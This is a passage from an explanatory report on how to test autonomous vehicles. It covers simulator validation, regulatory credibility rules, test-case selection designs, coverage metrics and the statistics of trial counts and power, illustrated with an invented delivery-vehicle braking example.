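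Experts usually choose the models by hand, then check the results by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data. According to Steimle and colleagues, this seldom produces objective evidence that the results are valid enough for a safety decision, and it takes too long when there are many test cases. They cite a calculation of 10³¹ possible cases for one set of scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. They advise caution because such figures rest on many assumptions, but even a far smaller number would be too many for experts to assign individually.

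The method describes what each configuration can do, then uses these descriptions to find the most suitable one for each case. It is meant to produce sufficiently valid results with as little effort as possible, but it still depends on expert knowledge for some inputs.

In the delivery example, suppose the team has validated the braking model for wet and dry roads but the camera model only for daylight. The team can run the 128 daytime combinations in simulation. The 128 night-time combinations are outside the camera model's validity domain, and running each once on the track would take 32 hours.

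A cheaper option would be to measure on the track how quickly the vehicle detects pedestrians at night and use those times in the simulator. The braking model is still valid, because brakes work the same way in the dark. But the team would have to measure detection times on both wet and dry roads at night. If it tested only on dry roads, it would miss any problems the camera has with reflections from a wet surface.

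Braun and colleagues want software to do much of this matching. They borrow the idea of a contract from software engineering, where it consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The contract for the braking model might assume asphalt and a speed of 20 to 50 km/h, and guarantee a stopping distance within 0.5 m of the real one. Each test case also has a contract, which states its conditions and how accurate the result must be. A combination of models is acceptable if it covers all those conditions and is at least that accurate. If several combinations qualify, the software can choose the one that needs the least computing.

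If no existing model qualifies, engineers can use the same mathematics in reverse to derive the requirements for a new model from the test case. A company could use these requirements to decide whether to pay for a better simulation model of the camera or rent the track for another week.

The software can also monitor each simulated run for conditions outside the contracts. For example, if the simulated vehicle unexpectedly speeds up to 55 km/h, the software can report when the braking model left its validity domain. The team can then discard the result or repeat the case on the track.

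This is still a concept, and Braun and colleagues have not shown that it works for large collections of real models. Someone has to write a contract for every model and test case, which could take as much effort as the method saves. If the engineers never considered worn tyres, the braking model's contract won't exclude them, so the monitor won't report them.

### Using simulation and track trials to improve each other

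The Pentagon's guidebook on simulation uses the term "model-test-model loop" for the cycle described earlier, which alternates between large simulated batches and a few realistic trials. The guidebook advises teams to start the loop before they have any real data.

The delivery team could begin by running each of the 256 combinations 100 times in simulation, changing the uncertain inputs slightly each time. These 25,600 runs would show which inputs matter most. At 50 km/h on a wet road, lowering the braking rate from 4.5 to 4.0 m/s² adds 2.7 m to the stopping distance, and an extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 1.4 m. The pedestrian's walking speed doesn't affect the distance the vehicle needs to stop once it starts to react. The US Department of Defense recommends collecting more real data on the inputs with strong effects, so the team should spend its first hours on the track measuring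 the brakes.

Teams can also use the simulated results to build a metamodel, a simpler statistical model that predicts the simulator's output. They can then estimate results for new conditions, such as 43 km/h, without running the full simulator again. But a metamodel of the original simulator would reproduce its faulty braking, so it can't replace track trials.

When the track results disagree with the simulation, the team should first check the track. The crew may have sprayed much more water on the surface than rain would leave. If the measurements are sound, the recordings can help locate the error. In the example, the real and simulated vehicles start braking at the same moment but slow down at different rates, so the fault is in the vehicle model.

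The team corrects the braking rate, verifies the new version and runs the whole batch again, because the earlier batch gave the wrong outcome in 16 combinations. The team then needs new track trials to validate the corrected simulator, because it used the first trials to make the correction.

If the team uses the track in this cycle only to confirm failures found in simulation, it will miss real failures that the simulator shows as safe stops. The original simulator has two such cases, at 50 km/h with 30 m of visibility and at 40 km/h with 20 m, and neither would reach the track. The team should therefore also run track tests of some cases that look safe in simulation, especially those in which the simulated vehicle only just stops in time.

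### What UN and EU rules require

The EU's credibility rules were in force in October 2026. They apply to automated parking and to fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, so a real version of the delivery vehicle could fall under them. A later amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking but left the section on simulator credibility unchanged.

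A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must write a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date. The handbook must explain the simulator's purpose, limits and assumptions, the data used to validate it, and how far its results may differ from reality. The manufacturer must also identify the inputs that most influence the results, estimate the uncertainty, and show that the people who validate and use the simulator are adequately trained. It must store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and it must be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the simulator includes random variation. The approval authority checks the documents and may run its own physical tests.

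These rules follow most of the validation steps above, and the assessment must define the conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator. A much harder requirement is that the manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. This is reasonable to ask of a brake model, but much harder to achieve with a camera model that feeds software trained on examples.

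The two UN regulations on automated driving contain identical rules but belong to separate international agreements (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*). Twelve parties, including the EU, China and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR*, 2026).

UN Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, in late January 2027.

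Both versions require manufacturers to validate their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The text the countries adopted in June also requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, a late change set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026).

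The UN rules leave a lot to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a leader of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict test methods and pass criteria. A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft due for further work before a UN meeting in September 2026.

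One proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run their confirmatory tests in simulation, within the scope and capability of the tools. They could then check many more cases than on a track. But if an assessor ran the 30 m case in the delivery company's original simulator, the simulated vehicle would again stop 1.6 m short of the pedestrian. Only a physical test, or a simulator with an independently measured braking rate, would show that the real vehicle hits her.

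## How are test cases selected from all the possible ones?

The delivery team could run its 256 combinations many times in a simulator. On the track, running each combination once takes 64 hours in total, so the team has to leave some out if it wants to repeat any. With a few dozen more parameters, it would have to leave most combinations out of the simulation too. Which cases it should keep depends on the test question.

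Starting from one case and changing one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when several parameters change together. Suppose the team starts at 20 km/h on a dry road by day, with the pedestrian visible from 40 m and walking at 1.4 m/s. Trying every other level of each parameter in turn gives 12 cases. The vehicle has room to stop in all 12, because the speed never rises while the distance is short or the road is wet. But in 64 of the 256 possible combinations, a vehicle with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds can't stop in time. None of the 12 cases covers a wet road at night, either. Changing one parameter at a time is more useful after a failure, for finding which change makes the failure go away.

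### Grids and fractions of grids

A full factorial design runs every combination of levels, here 256. It is the most thorough way to learn how performance varies with conditions, because the team can estimate the effect of each parameter and every joint effect. But each new parameter multiplies the number of runs.

Engineers often reduce the number of test cases by giving each parameter only two levels. The team might choose 30 and 50 km/h, 20 and 40 m, 0.8 and 3 m/s, day and night, and dry and wet, which makes 32 combinations. It can then select half of them by labeling one level of each parameter "low" and the other "high" (with night and wet as high) and keeping the cases with an odd number of highs. Each level appears in eight of these 16 cases, and each pair of levels from two different parameters appears in four.

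This half fraction makes some effects indistinguishable, or "aliased". The effect of each parameter is mixed with the joint effect of the other four, and the joint effect of each pair is mixed with that of the other three. This often does little harm, because joint effects of three or more parameters tend to be small.

It does matter in the stopping example. With these levels, the vehicle fails to stop in time only at 50 km/h, with 20 m of visibility, on a wet road, a joint effect of three parameters. The half fraction contains two such cases, one with a fast pedestrian by day and one with a slow pedestrian at night. A team that recorded only pass or fail would see two failures in the eight cases that pair "fast" with "day" or "slow" with "night", and none in the other eight. It might conclude that walking speed and light act together, although neither affects these failures.

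This false effect would disappear if the team recorded stopping distance in metres, because stopping distance depends on speed and road surface but not on how far away the pedestrian was. Running the other 16 cases would also remove it.

With two levels, the team also can't tell whether an effect is linear. A straight line between the wet stopping distances at 30 and 50 km/h would give about 22 m at 40 km/h, which is 1 m too long.

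### Covering arrays

If the team wants to know whether any combination makes the vehicle fail, it doesn't need to estimate effects. It only needs to include each combination it is worried about. A covering array is a set of cases that includes every combination of levels for any two parameters, or any three, or more. This array includes every pair in 16 cases:

| | Visible at 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m |
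|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 km/h** | 0.8 m/s, day, dry | 1.4 m/s, night, wet | 2 m/s, night, dry | 3 m/s, day, wet |
| **30 km/h** | 1.4 m/s, day, dry | 0.8 m/s, night, wet | 3 m/s, night, dry | 2 m/s, day, wet |
| **40 km/h** | 2 m/s, night, wet | 3 m/s, day, dry | 0.8 m/s, day, wet | 1.4 m/s, night, dry |
| **50 km/h** | 3 m/s, night, wet | 2 m/s, day, dry | 1.4 m/s, day, wet | 0.8 m/s, night, dry |

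No smaller set could include every pair, because the four speeds and four distances alone make 16 pairs. For the same reason, an array that includes every triple needs at least 64 cases, and 64 are enough.

In every wet-night case in the table, the pedestrian is visible from 10 or 20 m. If the camera fails to detect distant pedestrians on wet nights, these 16 cases won't reveal it, but the 64-case array includes wet nights at 30 and 40 m. Even when a combination is included, the team may not see it fail. The vehicle has room to stop in only two of the four wet-night cases, and if it fails on 20% of wet nights, it has a 64% chance of passing both of those cases.

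*Autonomous Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports research showing that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. NIST therefore recommends arrays that test all combinations of five to seven factors. One of its examples is a fatal crash of a car that was driving itself, which involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the height of the truck and its angle to the car. An array covering every combination of three factors might not have included these four together.

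The invented example has only five parameters, so "all combinations of five" means the full table. The method saves test cases when the list of parameters is longer. If 22 yes-or-no parameters were added, an array that includes every combination of values for any six parameters would need at least 512 cases, and probably several times as many, but that is still a tiny fraction of the billion or more possible combinations.

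The number of factors in a failure depends on how engineers describe it, though. The stop-sign detector that reacts to a shade of red has a one-factor fault if "red objects nearby" is a listed parameter. If it isn't listed, combining the other parameters won't help find the fault.

NIST also quotes a comparison by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), who tested driving systems with covering arrays, automated search and random cases. Arrays that covered every three-way combination of parameter values found all the types of fault in the experiments. Automated search and random cases also revealed faulty behaviour, but didn't always find every type.

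### Filling the space between the levels

A simulator can simulate any speed, so the team has no reason to limit itself to four speeds. If the simulator has no random variation, repeating a case gives the same result, so the team learns more from a new case. Space-filling designs spread the cases over the whole range of each parameter. They are useful for describing how performance varies, comparing a model with reality and building a metamodel.

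One common way to select test cases is a Latin hypercube. For 16 cases, the team divides the speed range into 16 equal slices of about 1.9 km/h, and does the same for distance and walking speed. It then combines the slices at random, using each one in exactly one case, so the cases cover 16 different speeds instead of four. Light and road surface have only two levels each, so the team could run a separate 16-case sample for each of the four combinations of light and surface, which makes 64 cases in all.

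Matching parameter values at random can produce a poor set of test cases. If speed and distance happen to rise together, from 20 km/h with 10 m to 50 km/h with 40 m, the vehicle can stop in time in every case, even on a wet road. To avoid this, the team can match the values at random many times and keep the set whose two closest cases are furthest apart. It can also use a low-dispersion sequence, which avoids large gaps between cases. According to NIST, Paracosm, a driving-test tool by Majumdar and colleagues, combines such sequences with combinatorial testing.

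Even well-spread test cases can include very few from a small but important region. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying speed, road friction and time to collision. An intermediate mode, in which the vehicle limits the damage, occupied only 1.9% of the feasible conditions. A set of 100 cases spread evenly over those conditions would include about two in that mode.

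### Sampling by frequency, and correcting for oversampling

If the team draws cases in proportion to how often they occur on the street, it doesn't have to decide which cases are dangerous or assume anything about how the software works. But most of the cases it draws are common and easy.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so a vehicle that follows random routes will rarely encounter one. They also argue that a vehicle can pass many tests by luck. In their example, two vehicles approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 m, even a vehicle that ignores the other will pass the test.

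Importance sampling reduces the waste. The team deliberately runs more of the rare, dangerous cases, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of trials and *x*ᵢ is the case used in trial *i*. The value of *f* is 1 if the vehicle failed and 0 if it didn't, *p* is the probability of that case on the street, and *q* is its probability in the test.

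Wet nights make up 2% of the delivery vehicle's encounters. If the team makes them 50% of its trials, each wet-night failure gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each failure in other conditions gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. In 1,000 trials, the team can expect 100 failures on wet nights and 2.5 in other conditions. The weighted total is 100 × 0.04 + 2.5 × 1.96 = 8.9, or 0.89% of the trials, which matches the failure rate on the street.

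But this estimate is no more precise than one from 1,000 ordinary encounters. Its standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.30. More than half of the weighted total comes from the 2.5 failures in other conditions, and that small number varies a lot by chance. If the team made wet nights about 11% of its trials, the standard error would fall to 0.25 points.

The method works much better when nearly all the failures occur in the rare cases. If the vehicle failed only on wet nights, 1,000 trials split equally would give as precise an estimate as about 28,000 ordinary encounters. So the team needs a fairly good idea of where failures occur before it chooses what to oversample. It also has to give every case that could fail some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for failures in cases that could never be selected.

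Another technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into steps that are each more common. For example, the vehicle might come within 5 m of the pedestrian in 10% of trials. In 10% of those it might come within 2 m, and 10% of those might end in contact. Multiplying the three gives a contact rate of 0.1%, and estimating each step takes far fewer trials than estimating the contact rate directly. For the later steps, the team starts new simulations from the near misses. The technique works only if failures develop gradually. A vehicle that usually stops 5 m short but occasionally doesn't detect the pedestrian at all may produce no near misses to start from.

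### Searching near the boundary

In adaptive search, the team uses the result of each trial to choose the next. The team often looks for the boundary between success and failure, where a pass-or-fail result is most informative.

At 50 km/h on a wet road, the invented vehicle takes 31.1 m to stop on average, and the distance varies by about 1.2 m either side. Suppose a software update slows its reaction by 0.1 seconds, so the average rises to 32.5 m. If the stopping distances follow a bell curve, the vehicle stops in time this often:

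| Visible distance | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0% | 0% |
| 32 m | 77% | 34% |
| 40 m | 100% | 100% |

The team already knows the outcome at 20 and 40 m, and no number of pass-or-fail trials there would reveal the slower reaction, whereas a few dozen trials at 32 m make the difference obvious. Of the 256 combinations, 32 have a visible distance within 1.5 m of the stopping distance, including 50 km/h with 30 m on a wet road and 50 km/h with 20 m on a dry one. A team that wants to compare two versions, or find the limits of one, should run many of its trials on these combinations.

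The team can find a boundary by repeated halving. If the vehicle hits the dummy at 20 m and stops in time at 40 m, the next trial is at 30 m, then at 25 or 35 m, depending on the result. Five trials narrow the range containing the boundary from 20 m to about 0.6 m. Near the boundary, chance variation makes single trials unreliable, so the team has to repeat them. Halving also assumes that a vehicle that stops in time at one distance will do so at every longer one.

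When there are many parameters, a search program needs a measure of danger to guide it. A common one is time to collision, the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. A genetic algorithm mixes the parameters of two dangerous cases to try to produce a more dangerous one, but the results are not always useful. For example, braking from 50 km/h with 30 m available on a wet road and braking from 30 km/h with 10 m available on a dry road are both close calls. Swapping the distances gives one case that no vehicle could pass and another in which the vehicle stops with about 21 m to spare.

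Search is a good way to find out whether a system can be made to fail, but the number of failures it finds can be misleading. AV-Fuzzer, a search program, produced 192 accidents, and a manual analysis cited by Li and colleagues attributed 151 of them to other vehicles. Another program, DoppelTest, generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest varied only in objects that did not affect what the tested vehicle should do.

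### Four open autopilots

The best demonstration of boundary search here is *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), which tested four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) in simulation. The vehicle had to merge onto a main road, change lanes, or cross a junction with either a yield sign or traffic lights.

Each test began with the vehicle at its braking distance from the point of conflict, so it could still stop. In the merging, lane-change and yield-sign tests, the researchers varied how far away a vehicle with right of way was and how far beyond the conflict point a stopped vehicle blocked the road. They first varied each distance from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, then added cases as close as 5 m apart wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going.

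The extra cases revealed accidents that the 40 m steps alone would have missed. When merging from a standstill, Autoware waited if the approaching vehicle was 200 m away and merged safely if it was 240 m away. But at 205 m, Autoware pulled out and hit the approaching vehicle whenever the road ahead was clear for at least 20 m. It also had accidents at 210 and 215 m when there was less room ahead, but none from 220 m onwards.

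With the approaching vehicle 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when the stopped vehicle was 5 to 30 m ahead and waited when it was 35 to 85 m ahead. When the stopped vehicle was 90 m or more ahead, Apollo merged and crashed, although it had more room. At the traffic lights, Apollo always set off from a standstill as the light turned yellow and was still in the junction when the side road got a green light.

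These accidents were avoidable, because the vehicle could always have waited. But the results come from particular software versions tested under restricted conditions. To make runs repeatable, Li and colleagues changed how Autoware schedules its modules, switched off an option in Apollo that lets several processes run at once, and held the random settings of the other two constant. With different settings, the accidents might happen at other distances or not at all. The tests also concentrated on difficult decisions, so the share of tests that ended in accidents isn't an estimate of the accident rate on real roads.

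### What coverage scores count

After choosing test cases, the team may want to measure how thoroughly the cases cover the possibilities. In conventional software, testers can measure how much of the program the tests have run. The standard for life-critical aviation software requires tests to show that every condition in every decision independently affects the outcome. NIST reports that this typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software budget. The method doesn't work for neural networks, because their behaviour comes from connections learned from data instead of written decisions. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a test activates, but NIST says it is far from clear that this has much to do with safety. Most recent proposals therefore measure how many situations the tests cover instead of how much code.

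The simplest scores divide each parameter into bins and count how many the tests have used. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a Scenario Coverage Index:

score = the average, over all parameters, of (bins tested ÷ bins defined)

A team can also give some parameters more weight than others. Chandra Shekar and Arab's tests had five parameters, similar to those in the invented example, with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins. After more than 1,000 runs they had used every bin, so the index was 1.0, which they describe as 100% coverage of the parameter space. But the bins make 15,120 combinations, and nine well-chosen runs would have been enough to use every bin and reach the same index. They report a separate figure of 87% for the combinations they identified as critical, which is more informative if you accept their definition of "critical".

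Combination coverage is stricter. NIST offers a tool that measures which combinations an existing set of tests includes and lists the missing ones. For the invented example, the results depend heavily on what the team counts:

| Set of test cases | Single levels | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cases, with speed and distance rising together | 100% | 40% | 13% | 1.6% |
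| 12 cases, changing one parameter at a time | 100% | 54% | 25% | 4.7% |
| 16-case covering array | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 64-case covering array | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The first row assumes that the four cases have different walking speeds and different combinations of light and road surface. The cases would score 1.0 on the Scenario Coverage Index, although the vehicle can stop in time in all four.

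Other scores count types of road situation. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks which of 95 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, appear in the recordings of a self-driving fleet. The types come from a large US study of everyday driving. People label a small number of clips, each about ten seconds long, and the researchers use these to train a large AI model that labels many more. They then train a much smaller model to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed. The smaller model can search large archives for missing situations with little computation, but it can repeat the larger model's mistakes. Because the list comes from a study of human drivers, it may also leave out situations that are difficult only for machines.

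A team can also derive coverage from formal rules. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) splits each rule into a condition and a required behaviour. For example, if the vehicle is a safe distance behind a bicycle and later ends up in front of it, the vehicle must keep a safe distance while passing. The program works out the different ways the condition can come about and generates simulations for them. In the stopping example, a pedestrian could end up in the vehicle's path because she walked into it or because the vehicle turned into the street she was crossing, and testing only the first case would cover only part of the rule.

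Saha and colleagues compared their program with three other ways of generating tests on two driving systems. On the most detailed of three coverage measures, the program covered more than twice as much as the best alternative, and it could match that alternative with a sixth of the simulations. However, these measures count how many ways of meeting the condition the tests include, which is what the program is designed to maximise. Klück and colleagues instead counted types of fault, which is closer to what a test team needs to know.

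Some frameworks measure coverage by counting hazards. Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe commands and parameter space, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods. They calculate coverage from the lists and ranges in their own framework, so a hazard that nobody listed wouldn't lower the score.

### Can coverage support a guarantee?

Sifakis and his co-authors think none of these scores can justify strong claims about safety. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that AI systems have no coverage criteria comparable to those for traditional software. He also says the number of simulated miles has "no technical value" as a criterion, because manufacturers have to explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones. Without coverage criteria, he argues, nobody can say when a vehicle is safe enough.

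Testers can never run every case, so they need a reason to believe that the results of the cases they ran are evidence about the others. According to Li and colleagues, the usual methods rely on two assumptions. The first, which they call rationality, is that a vehicle that passes a hard case will pass easier ones. The second, which they call determinacy, is that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if the test began at any point along the way.

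They tested both on eight autopilots, including four additional ones that use AI to go directly from sensor data to driving. Five of the eight, including all four AI autopilots, failed some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. Where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases for that type of situation. Changes that should have been irrelevant also affected driving. LMDrive, one of the AI autopilots, merged in front of a vehicle 35 m away but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first.

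None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. In the 2024 tests, Apollo needed 50.0 m to stop from 20 m/s, including 20.4 m after it had slowed to 15 m/s. But when it started braking at 15 m/s, it needed 31.7 m.

This braking result is less alarming than it sounds because Apollo's brakes take effect gradually, so a vehicle that is already braking can stop sooner than one that is just starting to. The invented vehicle behaves the same way because of its reaction time. On a wet road, it needs 8.7 m to stop from 30 km/h if it is already braking and 12.8 m if it is not. The team can account for this by making "already braking" a test condition. One of the acceleration results is more worrying. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5.0 m/s, but when the researchers restarted it from a point it had passed through on that run,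 it accelerated less and hit the approaching vehicle.

Li and colleagues conclude that, with present methods and autopilots, it is impossible to guarantee a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours of operation. They recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, so that a limited number of hard cases could represent many easier ones, but they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for the AI autopilots.

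People who rely on statistical evidence can reply that they don't need either assumption. If a vehicle fails easy cases unpredictably, those failures will turn up in a random sample of real encounters about as often as they occur on the street. Li and colleagues accept that statistical methods can estimate failure rates, but they object that many published rates come without any measure of their reliability and that the method takes too much driving, citing Kalra and Paddock's (2016) calculation of more than 11 billion miles. Sifakis himself wants testers to choose scenarios based on a statistical analysis of real situations, so the two sides disagree more about whether anyone can collect enough evidence than about the principle.

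Researchers who work with scenarios tend to claim less. Yildiz and colleagues say that testing in varied conditions, including rare and hazardous ones, increases confidence, but that exposing a vehicle to every unsafe event is usually impractical. Arab and colleagues acknowledge that a complete formal treatment of complex real situations is not possible, and they combine several methods instead. Like NIST, they also treat coverage as a way to find what the tests have missed.

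The criticism doesn't affect that use. The delivery team can see that its 16-case array has no wet night with the pedestrian visible beyond 20 m, whether or not its vehicle is rational. But it can't conclude that the vehicle is safe because the array covers 100% of pairs, since that assumes the untested cases would turn out like the tested ones. Nor should it assume that a vehicle that passes the 32 cases near the boundary will pass the easier ones. If the vehicle failed even 2% of easy cases, it would exceed the company's 1% limit, so the team should reserve some trials for randomly selected cases that look easy.

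## How many trials are needed, and what is settled before the first?

The delivery company can check its 1% limit with a random sample of encounters, if the sample is large enough. The simplest plan allows no failures. If the invented vehicle fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a vehicle exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

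(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a limit of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 clean trials. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. At 15 minutes each, the trials take about 75 hours on the track for the 1% limit and 749 hours for the 0.1% limit.

Good vehicles can also fail the test. A vehicle that fails in only 0.2% of encounters has a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The team can make the test fairer by running more trials. Allowing at most two failures in 628 trials gives the same 95% confidence, and the 0.2% vehicle would pass that test 87% of the time. The delivery vehicle, at 0.89%, is within the limit but would probably fail either test, because distinguishing 0.89% from 1% takes far more trials.

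The formula assumes that the trials are sampled from the conditions in which the vehicle will be used. Suppose the team never tests on wet nights because they are inconvenient. In all other conditions the vehicle fails 0.5% of the time, so it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. In the rainier city described earlier, its true failure rate is 2.45%, and it would pass 299 properly sampled trials less than 0.1% of the time.

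The trials must also be independent, which they aren't if they share a cause of success or failure. If the crew cleans the camera every morning, every trial that day benefits. If the developers change the software after 150 trials, the trials before and after the change are two shorter tests of different versions of the vehicle.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to make a strong case against proving safety by driving. They applied it to deaths on US roads, which then stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred vehicles 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need more than 11 billion miles.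 For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. From its figures, that works out to about three such crashes where 58 would be expected. A count that small is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about nine crashes, which would still be 85% fewer.

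An independent study also found fewer crashes, with a smaller difference for less serious ones. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the comparison used 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion miles of human driving. More human miles would hardly improve the comparison, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

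The comparison has limits. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways in that period, and Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that they tended to use slower streets. They had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where they had driven few miles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show how the cars compare with the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. The IIHS president said the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

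Deaths remain harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but human drivers at the 2013 rate would have a 58% chance of none in 50 million miles. Waymo's later total is close to 275 million miles, but those miles were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another vehicle, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If that death counts regardless of fault, the one-failure version of the formula requires about 435 million miles. The national death rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

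Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths but too pessimistic about how quickly fleets would grow. They had also said that fleets could assess crashes much sooner, especially if the vehicles were much better than people. But they asked what a developer could prove before release, and most of Waymo's evidence came after release, from successive software versions. Waymo uses a separate process to approve each release and treats the crash data as a later check on that process.

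A different test question could need fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention testing only whether the vehicles are no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If the vehicles are actually better, this is easier to show than superiority, but someone has to justify how much worse counts as "slightly".

### Power

When the team compares two conditions, it has to plan for the chance of missing a real difference. Suppose the vehicle stops in time in 95% of trials on dry roads and 85% on wet ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs about 140 trials in each condition:

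*n* per condition ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.85)²

This gives 137, and a slightly more careful version gives 141. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 20 trials in each condition, the power would be under 20%, so the test would likely find "no significant difference" even though the vehicle fails three times as often in the wet. To tell 95% from 90%, the team would need about 435 trials per condition.

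A good design uses each trial in more than one comparison. If the team spreads 280 trials equally over dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights, it can compare 140 wet trials with 140 dry ones, and also 140 night trials with 140 day ones. But if the road surface matters only at night, the team has to compare 70 wet-night trials with 70 dry-night ones, and its power to tell 95% from 85% falls to about 50%. A plan therefore has several power figures, and a single figure on its cover may be for the easiest comparison. *Power Analysis Tutorial* (2016), from a US test workshop, warns that the many values, one for each factor, response and design, can confuse people.

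The number of trials also depends on what is measured. If the team measures stopping distance in metres, it needs only about a dozen trials of each version to detect a software update that adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time at 50 km/h, given the usual variation of 1.2 m.

DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* presents power and confidence as a way for decision-makers to judge how much testing is enough and to weigh its cost against certainty. To do this, they need to know what size of effect the test was designed to detect. A test with 80% power to detect a 10-point change may easily miss a 5-point one, and a 5-point rise in contacts with pedestrians would matter a great deal.

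### Repeats are not new conditions

The 16-case covering array described earlier takes four hours to run once. If the team runs each case 20 times, it has 320 trials, apparently enough for the 1% limit. But 20 trials of one case share the same speed, distance, pedestrian and light, so they tend to turn out alike. Statisticians describe this with a within-case correlation, *r*, which is 0 if trials of the same case are no more alike than trials of different cases and 1 if they always agree. For *n* trials in total, with *m* for each case, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

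*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 320 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 30.5. If all 320 trials passed, they would support a failure rate below roughly 10%. Even that assumes the 16 cases are a representative sample of street conditions, which a covering array isn't designed to provide.

Other ways of dividing the 320 trials give more information about untested conditions:

| Cases | Trials of each | Equivalent independent trials if *r* = 0.5 |
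|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 64 | 5 | 107 |
| 320 | 1 | 320 |

Repeats are still useful. Only repeats can show that the vehicle passes a particular case 19 times out of 20, which a regulator with a fixed list of cases may want to know. They also provide the data for estimating *r*. But if nothing fails, the team can't estimate *r* from its pass-or-fail results and has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

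The same formula applies to trials that share a wet afternoon, a crew or a test dummy. If a team reports only the total number of trials, readers cannot correct for these shared conditions.

### Random order and blocks

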